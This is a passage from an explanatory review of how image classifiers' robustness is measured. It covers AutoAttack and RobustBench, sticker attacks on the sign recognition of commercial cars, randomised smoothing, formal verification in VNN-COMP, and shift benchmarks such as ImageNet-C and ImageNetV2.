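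AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, made the test depend less on the tester's skill and goodwill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and a third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients, so a defence that only hides its gradients may still fail against it. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. If one attack breaks 30 images out of 100 and another breaks 25, including 10 that the first missed, robust accuracy is at most 60%.

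RobustBench, a leaderboard built on AutoAttack, started in the same year. Its entry rules exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation procedure for each answer, because a standard attack can easily mismeasure their robustness. The site also publishes many of the models, so anyone can repeat the test. In an example from its documentation, a model has a robust accuracy of 58.0% under a simple PGD attack on 50 images. The same model has 59.53% under AutoAttack on the full test. With only 50 images, the 95% interval for the PGD figure runs from about 44% to 72%, so the two results are consistent and don't show that the simple attack is stronger.

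The organisers acknowledge that adaptive attacks "cannot be standardized by definition", and they publish the best figure that anyone has found beside the AutoAttack score. The difference can be large:

| CIFAR-10 entry | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading network | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Leading network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Fourth-ranked network | 71.07% | 71.07% |
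| Fourth-ranked network with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse is an operation that developers add to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. It appears to improve both networks under AutoAttack, but when testers used APGD and BPDA to attack the MeanSparse versions of both networks, they scored below the originals. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody seems to have attacked the originals with the same effort. Still, it leaves no good evidence that MeanSparse adds any robustness. Bunzel used only the AutoAttack scores and so names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

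The neural ODE entry, a network that uses differential equations, fell further. It would rank fifth on AutoAttack scores alone, but it ranks sixteenth because testers fooled it with images they made by attacking the network it was based on. A gap of one or two points therefore gives a buyer little reason to choose one of the top few entries over another.

### The standard test since 2020

AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, two years after the network was published. The full test still takes a lot of computing power, so that paper's experiments used three of AutoAttack's attacks and a quarter of the test images, which gave scores about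 half a point higher than RobustBench's.

More researchers now test a model against kinds of change that it was not trained on. An attacker limited to changing each value by at most 8/255 cannot change one value by 0.5, but can do so if the limit is instead 0.5 on the straight-line length of the whole change and no other value changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten RobustBench models under three such kinds of limit, each at several sizes, to support its claim that testing under a single limit misses some of the worst failures. Buyers should therefore not treat a RobustBench score as a measure of robustness to attack in general. Many researchers have moved on to language models, where testers also find that fixed attacks miss weaknesses.

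### Stickers on road signs

All of these scores come from image files, so they may not show how robust systems in use are. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) noted that it was unclear how the standard threat model applied to real deployments of vision models.

Cars are the best-studied case. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions, and presents this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. That study tested a single car, and later studies tended to test one or none.

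*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from top-selling brands in the United States. The team reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car. Since outsiders cannot see inside a carmaker's software, they designed each sticker on two publicly available detectors and then tried it on the cars, a method called a transfer attack. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, including one that could recognise both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, and the team drove each one three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

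Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, although both worked in all three runs. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer to other academic models.

| Attack | Success on the model it was designed on, as reproduced | Transfer to other academic models, as first reported | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
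| SIB | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The laboratory figures were wrong about both the attacks' success rates and their ranking. FTE had looked by far the most dangerous in the laboratory but was the only attack that never worked on the cars. Three attacks are too few to show that laboratory rankings are useless, and three runs per combination are also few, since an attack that succeeds half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. But both successes were against stop signs on the same car, and a driver who relied on that car's display could miss a junction, so the average of 6.67% understates the risk for that car.

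Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from how cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If a sticker has a 90% chance of fooling the detector at each of ten independent moments, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If a fake sign has only a 10% chance of being detected at each moment, its chance of being detected at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

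When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for this memory, the reported success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The correction can also raise the success rates of other attacks, because fake signs are easier to plant than a frame-by-frame average suggests.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every sticker and the car that two stickers fooled did have it. The carmakers' detectors may differ too much from the public ones, or their training data may have made them harder to fool. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It shows that published attack success rates transferred badly to these cars, but because it did not measure the robust accuracy of the cars' own detectors, it can't show whether a detector with a higher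 RobustBench-style score would be safer on the road. No published study appears to have made that comparison.

Results on commercial image services are similar. Papers have reported success rates above 95% for attacks that need fewer than 1,000 queries to a model. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks directly on cloud services, found them less effective than earlier papers had suggested, and attributed the overestimates to several common mistakes.

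### What attackers do instead

The tests on cars and cloud services used attacks that researchers had designed. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked at what criminals do. Their team included people from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. Their materials include 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and an analysis of entries to a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors. They concluded that real attackers use simple tactics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's team could not identify any attacker who computed gradients.

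Evidence from network security supports the same conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. An intruder normally has no access to the detector's parameters and may not even be able to query it, but can change traffic blindly without doing either. An altered message or program must also still do its job to be useful to the attacker, a physical constraint that does not apply to pixels.

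Lists of supposedly real attacks need to be read with some care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined well-known cases, mostly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. In some, academics had attacked a live product without malice, which proves that the attack is possible but is little evidence of who would want to carry it out.

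The evidence makes it unlikely that AutoAttack's success rate resembles the rate at which criminals succeed, but it doesn't prove that gradient attacks never happen. Attackers don't publish their methods, and a company that finds an odd image in its logs may be unable to tell how somebody made it. An attacker could also run a ready-made program from a library such as ART without understanding the mathematics.

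### Bounding harm and forecasting it

Defenders of worst-case tests can reply that the tests are meant to measure what a classifier can withstand, not to forecast attacks. An engineer likewise checks whether a bridge can carry its maximum load without predicting how often such a load will cross it. If a classifier withstands every change up to *ε*, no attack within that limit will succeed, however clever the attacker is or however often attacks happen. On this view, the test is worth running even if the attack rate is low today, because attackers may switch to better methods once the simple ones stop working.

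This is a good reason to measure the worst case, but AutoAttack only partly measures it. The classifier with the leading score of 73.71% has already failed under attack on 26.29% of the images, and a better attack may make it fail on some of the rest, as happened to MeanSparse. Only a certificate can guarantee a minimum accuracy under attack. The condition about *ε* also excludes some of the most practical attacks. A sticker changes a small part of a road sign by far more than eight levels out of 255, so a classifier could be perfectly robust by RobustBench's measure and still miss a stop sign with a sticker on it.

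The choice of model also depends on how often attacks occur, because robustness lowers accuracy on clean images. Suppose a company must choose between RobustBench's ordinary network and its top-ranked model, and a share *q* of the images it receives have been attacked within the 8/255 limit. The ordinary network gets 94.78% of the clean images right and none of the attacked ones, so its overall accuracy is 94.78(1 − *q*). The top-ranked model's is 93.68(1 − *q*) + 73.71*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 1.5%, or one image in 68. If the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5% of clean images right and again none of the attacked ones, replaces the ordinary network in this comparison, the break-even share rises to about 7.3%.

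These figures weight all errors equally. If an error caused by an attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the leader is a better choice than RobustBench's ordinary network once about one image in 6,700 is attacked. A company that filters uploads from strangers might well face a higher rate of attack than that. For a camera that sorts parts inside a locked factory, the ordinary network is probably the better choice.

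## Randomised smoothing and formal verification, which prove robustness

When an attack on a classifier fails, the tester learns only that one search, in the time allowed, found no change to the input that caused an error. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify 260 inputs chosen in advance while classifying the inputs around them correctly. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with a PGD search that took 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted errors, and RobustBench's standard test would have counted those cases as robust.

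A certificate rules out hidden errors within its stated limit. Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for networks of any size, but each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Formal verification, which the ISO/IEC 24029 standards cover, calculates the outputs a network can produce over a whole range of inputs. It doesn't use sampling, but it needs much more computation as networks grow.

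### Randomised smoothing

The method turns an ordinary classifier into a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image in four steps:

1. The software makes 100 copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to each, and runs the classifier on them. The most common answer becomes the candidate.
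2. It repeats this with 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many give the candidate answer.
3. From that count it calculates a lower bound *p* on the probability of the candidate answer, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If *p* is above one half, it reports the certified radius *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It gives the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability *p*. If *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Changing the image by a straight-line distance of less than 0.64 therefore cannot alter the majority answer.

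The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images largely overlap. If an attacker moves the image by *δ*, the candidate's probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*). In the example, this lower bound is 75% after a change of length 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from *p* and *σ* alone.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a large image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is 0.4 of a grey level on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker could instead change a single value by 163 levels. RobustBench's limit of 8/255 per value would allow a change with a total length of about 12.2 in an image this size, 19 times the certified radius.

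More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to classify. For each radius, Cohen and colleagues reported the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

| Radius | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Noise level *σ* |
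|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

To raise these scores, developers train the underlying classifier on noisy images, and some later methods add adversarial training.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Using fewer copies is quicker but gives a smaller radius. With *σ* at 0.5, the radius is at most about 1.9 with 100,000 copies and 0.75 with 100. A company could certify its test images slowly and then use a vote of 100 copies in daily operation, which took 0.15 seconds per image. That vote abstained on 12% of images in one ImageNet test, and an attacker can make it abstain more often. The certificates don't apply if the company runs the underlying classifier without the vote. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

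### Exact verification and the ACAS Xu networks

A verifier starts with the permitted range of inputs and calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer can take. It uses those bounds to calculate bounds for the next layer, and so on to the output. If the final bounds exclude every wrong answer, the proof is complete. The bounds are often too wide to do this, because the simplest calculation treats the neurons as independent when they all depend on the same inputs.

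Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two neurons, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The output is their sum, and the developer wants to prove that it stays below 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds gives a bound of 2 on the output, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the problem into *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0. In each half, one of the neurons is always zero, so the output is at most 1, which proves the claim.

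*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes branch and bound as dividing a problem until methods that need little computation can prove each piece. A ReLU, a neuron of the form max(0, *z*), is either on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. With good bounds, the verifier can determine the state of many neurons at once and skip most of these combinations. But the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

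The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives turn advice for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table, which needed over 2 GB of memory according to *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on an early verifier. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes each network as having 300 neurons in six layers. Each takes five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A safety property might require that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

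There are ten such properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, so verification can also uncover faults.

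An ACAS Xu proof covers a whole region of flight situations, whereas an image certificate covers only images close to a given one. But the ACAS Xu proof concerns a single piece of advice, and whether aircraft collide depends on a sequence of them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore combined network verification with a model of how the aircraft move, and proved two complete systems safe. Both were simplified open-source designs, because some of the real systems were not public.

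### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers. Its 2026 results cover 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track by finding either a proof or a counterexample. These are its results on six of the tasks:

| Task | Parameters per network | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
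| Life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Road signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's size alone doesn't reliably show how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is nearly 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the winning tool proved every VGG-16 check and only 62% of those on the transformers. Difficulty also depends on the kind of network and on which changes to the input are allowed, and some of the VGG-16 checks let only one pixel vary. No tool proved any of the checks on road signs, where the networks use weights of only +1 and −1 to save computing power. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model, which has billions.

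These shares don't estimate how robust typical networks are, because the people who proposed several of the tasks removed checks that were too easy. For the transformers, they also removed images that an attack could break. Other checks are still easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then one round of bounding, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 checks.

One task gives a good idea of how much accuracy networks lose when they are trained to be provably robust. Its six networks were trained with calculated bounds in the loss, which makes them easier to verify. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the most robust network classifies 57.19% of clean images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that this network is both correct and robust on 35.49% of the test images and ran out of time on 1.34%, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%.

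For RobustBench's leading network, the corresponding figures are 93.68% and at most 73.71%. The two networks would be equally robust only if its true robust accuracy were about half the measured figure. Better attacks have usually lowered the top RobustBench entries' scores by only a few points, so the uncertified network is probably more robust, though a buyer who needs a guarantee can't get one for it.

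### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers and missing counterexamples together and found 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools had none, including the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

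The counts include both minor and serious faults. Agate's developer blames its poor result partly on a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Such a bug would cause false alarms, but a false proof is far more dangerous because it could lead a regulator to approve an unsafe network.

False proofs are also harder to catch. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. If nobody finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full points. In 2023 a tool called Marabou returned proofs for every check on the vision transformers, but the organisers later found these were unsound, meaning the reasoning did not support them. On the same task in 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but the competition can't show whether its proofs are right,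 because the task excludes images with easily found counterexamples.

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with planted errors, so any proof that such a network is robust must be false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou produced false proofs. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each had a mode that "proved" all nine flawed cases robust. Both tools used a software library with a bug in how it handled average pooling, an operation that shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values. Checking one tool's proofs with the other would therefore have missed the bug. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases.

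Rounding in computer arithmetic causes another kind of error. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 1 in exact arithmetic, but 0 in the single precision that many networks use. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and its result can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved a verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network.

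Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic. All the verifiers they tested failed to detect it, including those that handle their own rounding errors correctly. Someone has to plant such behaviour on purpose, so the danger is greatest with networks from an untrusted supplier. One possible remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within a known limit.

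VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of rounding. Earlier contests allowed counterexamples to break the input limits slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same check could both count as correct. A counterexample must now meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run every network with the same software version. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to trust the verifier.

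### What a proof covers in use

A certificate for a test image does not cover images that a camera records later. Smoothing can certify new images as they arrive, but 110 seconds per image is too slow for a moving car. A certificate also does not prove that the classifier's answer is correct. If a classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the software may certify that no small change to the image would alter that wrong answer.

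An ordinary pixel certificate doesn't cover rotations, unfamiliar objects or sensor faults unless someone models them. If a fault turns one white row of a 224-by-224 image black, 672 values change by 1 and the total length of the change is about 26, or 40 times the radius of 0.64. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies the same distance in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) covers attempts to certify regions of other shapes and results on the limits of smoothing.

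Researchers have modelled some realistic changes. In VNN-COMP's MetaRoom task, software calculates how each pixel could vary as an indoor robot's camera moves or turns, and the verifier checks every combination of those pixel values. Three tools proved robustness in 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree, and a working robot's camera surely shakes more than that. The six counterexamples may also combine pixel values that no single camera position produces.

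Another task covers shear, which slants handwritten digits. It connects the classifier to a network that draws the slanted digits, and the two are verified together. Six tools settled all 72 checks, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The proofs cover only the distortions that the drawing network can produce, so their relevance to real slanted digits depends on how realistic its drawings are.

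Nobody appears to have checked whether networks with higher certified accuracy fail less often in ordinary use. To forecast failures from a certificate, a company would need to know how often real changes to inputs stay within the certified limit, and none of these benchmarks measures that.

### Proofs in aviation

Proofs suit aviation because its regulators already expect strong evidence about safety-critical software. Collins Aerospace contributed the competition task on the life of aircraft components. Some of its checks test whether a network's estimate stays within limits when up to 16 sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Seven tools settled all 62 checks, so current tools can easily handle networks of this size. Collins had also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on a 2023 report about using formal methods to show that developers have trained a network properly.

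EASA's guidance sets objectives but doesn't specify the tools for meeting them, so a developer may offer a proof as evidence but doesn't have to. EASA already applies its first two concept papers on AI to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules don't fully cover. It has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation. A developer who submits a proof will presumably still have to show that the verified range of inputs matches real flights and that the onboard computer's rounding doesn't invalidate the result.

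## ImageNet-C and tests on newly collected images

Fog, a dirty lens or a new camera can change an image far more than the limits in attack tests and certificates allow. Testers can simulate many such changes with software, as AI Verify's corruption test does, or collect new photographs. Simulation is cheap and any laboratory can repeat the test, but new photographs are closer to the images a system receives in use. A carmaker that can afford only simulation needs to know whether a good score on simulated fog means good performance in real fog.

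### Graded corruptions in ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known set of artificially corrupted images. Software applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet's validation photographs. Each kind is applied at five levels, from barely visible to severe, producing 75 altered versions of every photograph.

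Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error rates by those of AlexNet, an early network. For corruption *c* and severity levels *s* from 1 to 5, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = Σ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower scores are better. The relative mCE first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so it shows how much the corruptions add to the error rate.

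Suppose AlexNet's error rates at the five levels of fog are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and a newer network's are 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 80%. The sums are 350 and 265, so the newer network's corruption error is 265/350, or 76%. On clean images, AlexNet's error rate is 43.5% and the newer network's is 24%. Subtracting these clean error rates at each level reduces the sums to 132.5 and 145, so the newer network's relative corruption error is 145/132.5, or 109%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog raises its error rate more than it raises AlexNet's.

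The real figures for ResNet-50, a widely used network, are similar, with an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better designs had made networks more accurate but barely changed their robustness to corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the world. But their score, the mCE, gives frost the same weight as JPEG compression, and the worst fog the same weight as the faintest, so it does not predict how often a model will err in use.

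### The 2020 study of natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested whether robustness to artificially altered images carries over to unaltered photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. 78 of the models were trained normally, and 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training. Most of the rest were trained on far more data.

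The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions and several PGD attacks. Seven others used natural images. One was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects in varied scenes. Four came from video, including two that scored a model on the worst of several nearly identical frames. The last, ImageNet-A, contains pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

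Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the old images to 75% on the new ones, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. They compare each model's accuracy on the new images with that expected of an ordinary model with the same accuracy on the old images. The expected figures in this table are invented for illustration.

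| Model | Old images | New images | Loss in points | Expected on new images | Difference from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 72% | +3 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 | 82% | −6 |

The last column is effective robustness. If acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on old and new images, and *β* is the curve that ordinary models follow, then

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

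B is the better model to use, since its accuracy on the new images is 76% and A's is 75%. If half the images in use resemble the old ones, B's lead grows, with 83% accuracy against A's 77.5%. But A is more interesting to a researcher, because something its developers did seems to protect it from the change between the old and new images.

A technique can raise effective robustness while lowering a model's accuracy on the shifted data, acc₂. To measure this change in accuracy, Taori and colleagues define relative robustness, *τ* = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*), where *f*′ is the model with the technique and *f* the same model without it. On one of the worst-frame video tests, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for the ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points. The adversarially trained models were less sensitive to small changes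 between frames than their low accuracy would suggest, but the ordinary models still classified more of the worst frames correctly.

The study's main finding was that robustness to artificial image changes carried over poorly to new photographs. Across the models with special training or extra data, average effective robustness to many corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in the other. For PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked robustness on the new photographs better, but models trained on those two corruptions still gained little on new photographs.

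A test built from one model's failures may be hard mainly for that model and weaker ones, as happened with ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A, so later models' scores rose quickly.

### Data augmentation and larger training sets

The easiest way to improve a corruption score is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 69.3% when its training included images that software had repainted in other visual styles. The repainting is meant to make a network rely less on surface texture. A larger network can help even more. ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2% without such augmentation. The easiest form of augmentation would be to train on the test's own corruptions,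 but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and supply four other corruptions for tuning. In earlier experiments, training on one type of blur did not protect networks against other types.

On natural images, the benefit of augmentation depends on the shift. Taori and colleagues also examined ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. On this set, combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, raised a model 11.2 points above the ordinary curve. On ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs, most augmentation techniques gave almost no benefit. Training on varied textures plausibly helps a model recognize a bronze sculpture of a dog but not a new photograph of a real one.

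Larger and more varied training sets were the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts, and in 2020 the gains were small. A model trained with 300 million extra images cut the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below the curve. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet's usual training set. Accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change, so adding images probably does not improve robustness by itself.

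In later tests, CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, did far better on several of the natural variants than models with smaller training sets and the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) cites research that attributes this mainly to the diversity of CLIP's training data.

Web data also makes ImageNet-C harder to interpret. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are easy to find in LAION, a huge public collection of web images. A model trained on LAION may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data already included such damage. The paper's replacement benchmark uses six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Of the 58 vision models and 19 people tested on it, the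 best models matched or beat the best people.

A model that handles blur only because it saw blur in training still serves a buyer whose cameras produce blurred images. But it may fail on unfamiliar distortions, which LAION-C tests more directly. LAION-C's images include mosaics of unrelated photographs, which no camera is likely to produce, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a model will work in any particular use.

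### Accuracy on the line

In the 2020 study, ordinary models' accuracy on the old data predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found the same pattern across many other pairs of old and new data. They plot each model as a point, with accuracy on old data on one axis and accuracy on new data on the other. The points fall close to a straight line after both accuracies are transformed with Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function also used in randomised smoothing. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that the line accounts for.

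| Old data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with imitation fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at other sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at other sites | 63 | 0.536 |

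The satellite result comes closest to predicting how well a model will perform in ordinary use, because the new images were taken years after the old ones and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate.

A tester can use the line to save labelling and testing. After measuring a few dozen models on a labelled sample of new images, the tester fits the line and uses it to predict any similar model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the old ones. The line predicts the level of accuracy as well as the model's rank. Changing a network's size or settings, training it longer or giving it more of the same data usually moves it along the line.

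Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation, in which two classes are round clouds of points with a straight boundary between them. A classifier's accuracy is Φ(*m*), where *m* is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If the shift moves the centres closer together, so that *m* falls to 70% of its old value for every classifier, then Φ⁻¹ of each accuracy also falls to 70%. Accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% become about 72%, 82% and 88%. The 72% and 82% are the expected figures for models A and B in the table.

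The argument requires that the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the models. An attacker tailors the change to the model, so the line can't be used to predict accuracy under attack. A model can also score above the line if its pretraining data contains information about the shift.

Noise can also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and when the team made the noise vary in the same way, R² rose to 0.93.

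### Where better models do worse

For tissue slides, a model's accuracy on hospitals in its training data was not a useful predictor of its accuracy on a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new one.

The line relating accuracy on old data to accuracy on new data can even slope downwards. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several datasets on which models that did better on old data did worse on new data. On these datasets, a developer who follows the common practice of keeping only the models with the best scores on old data would discard the ones that do best on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data together with irrelevant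 features can be enough to reverse the slope.

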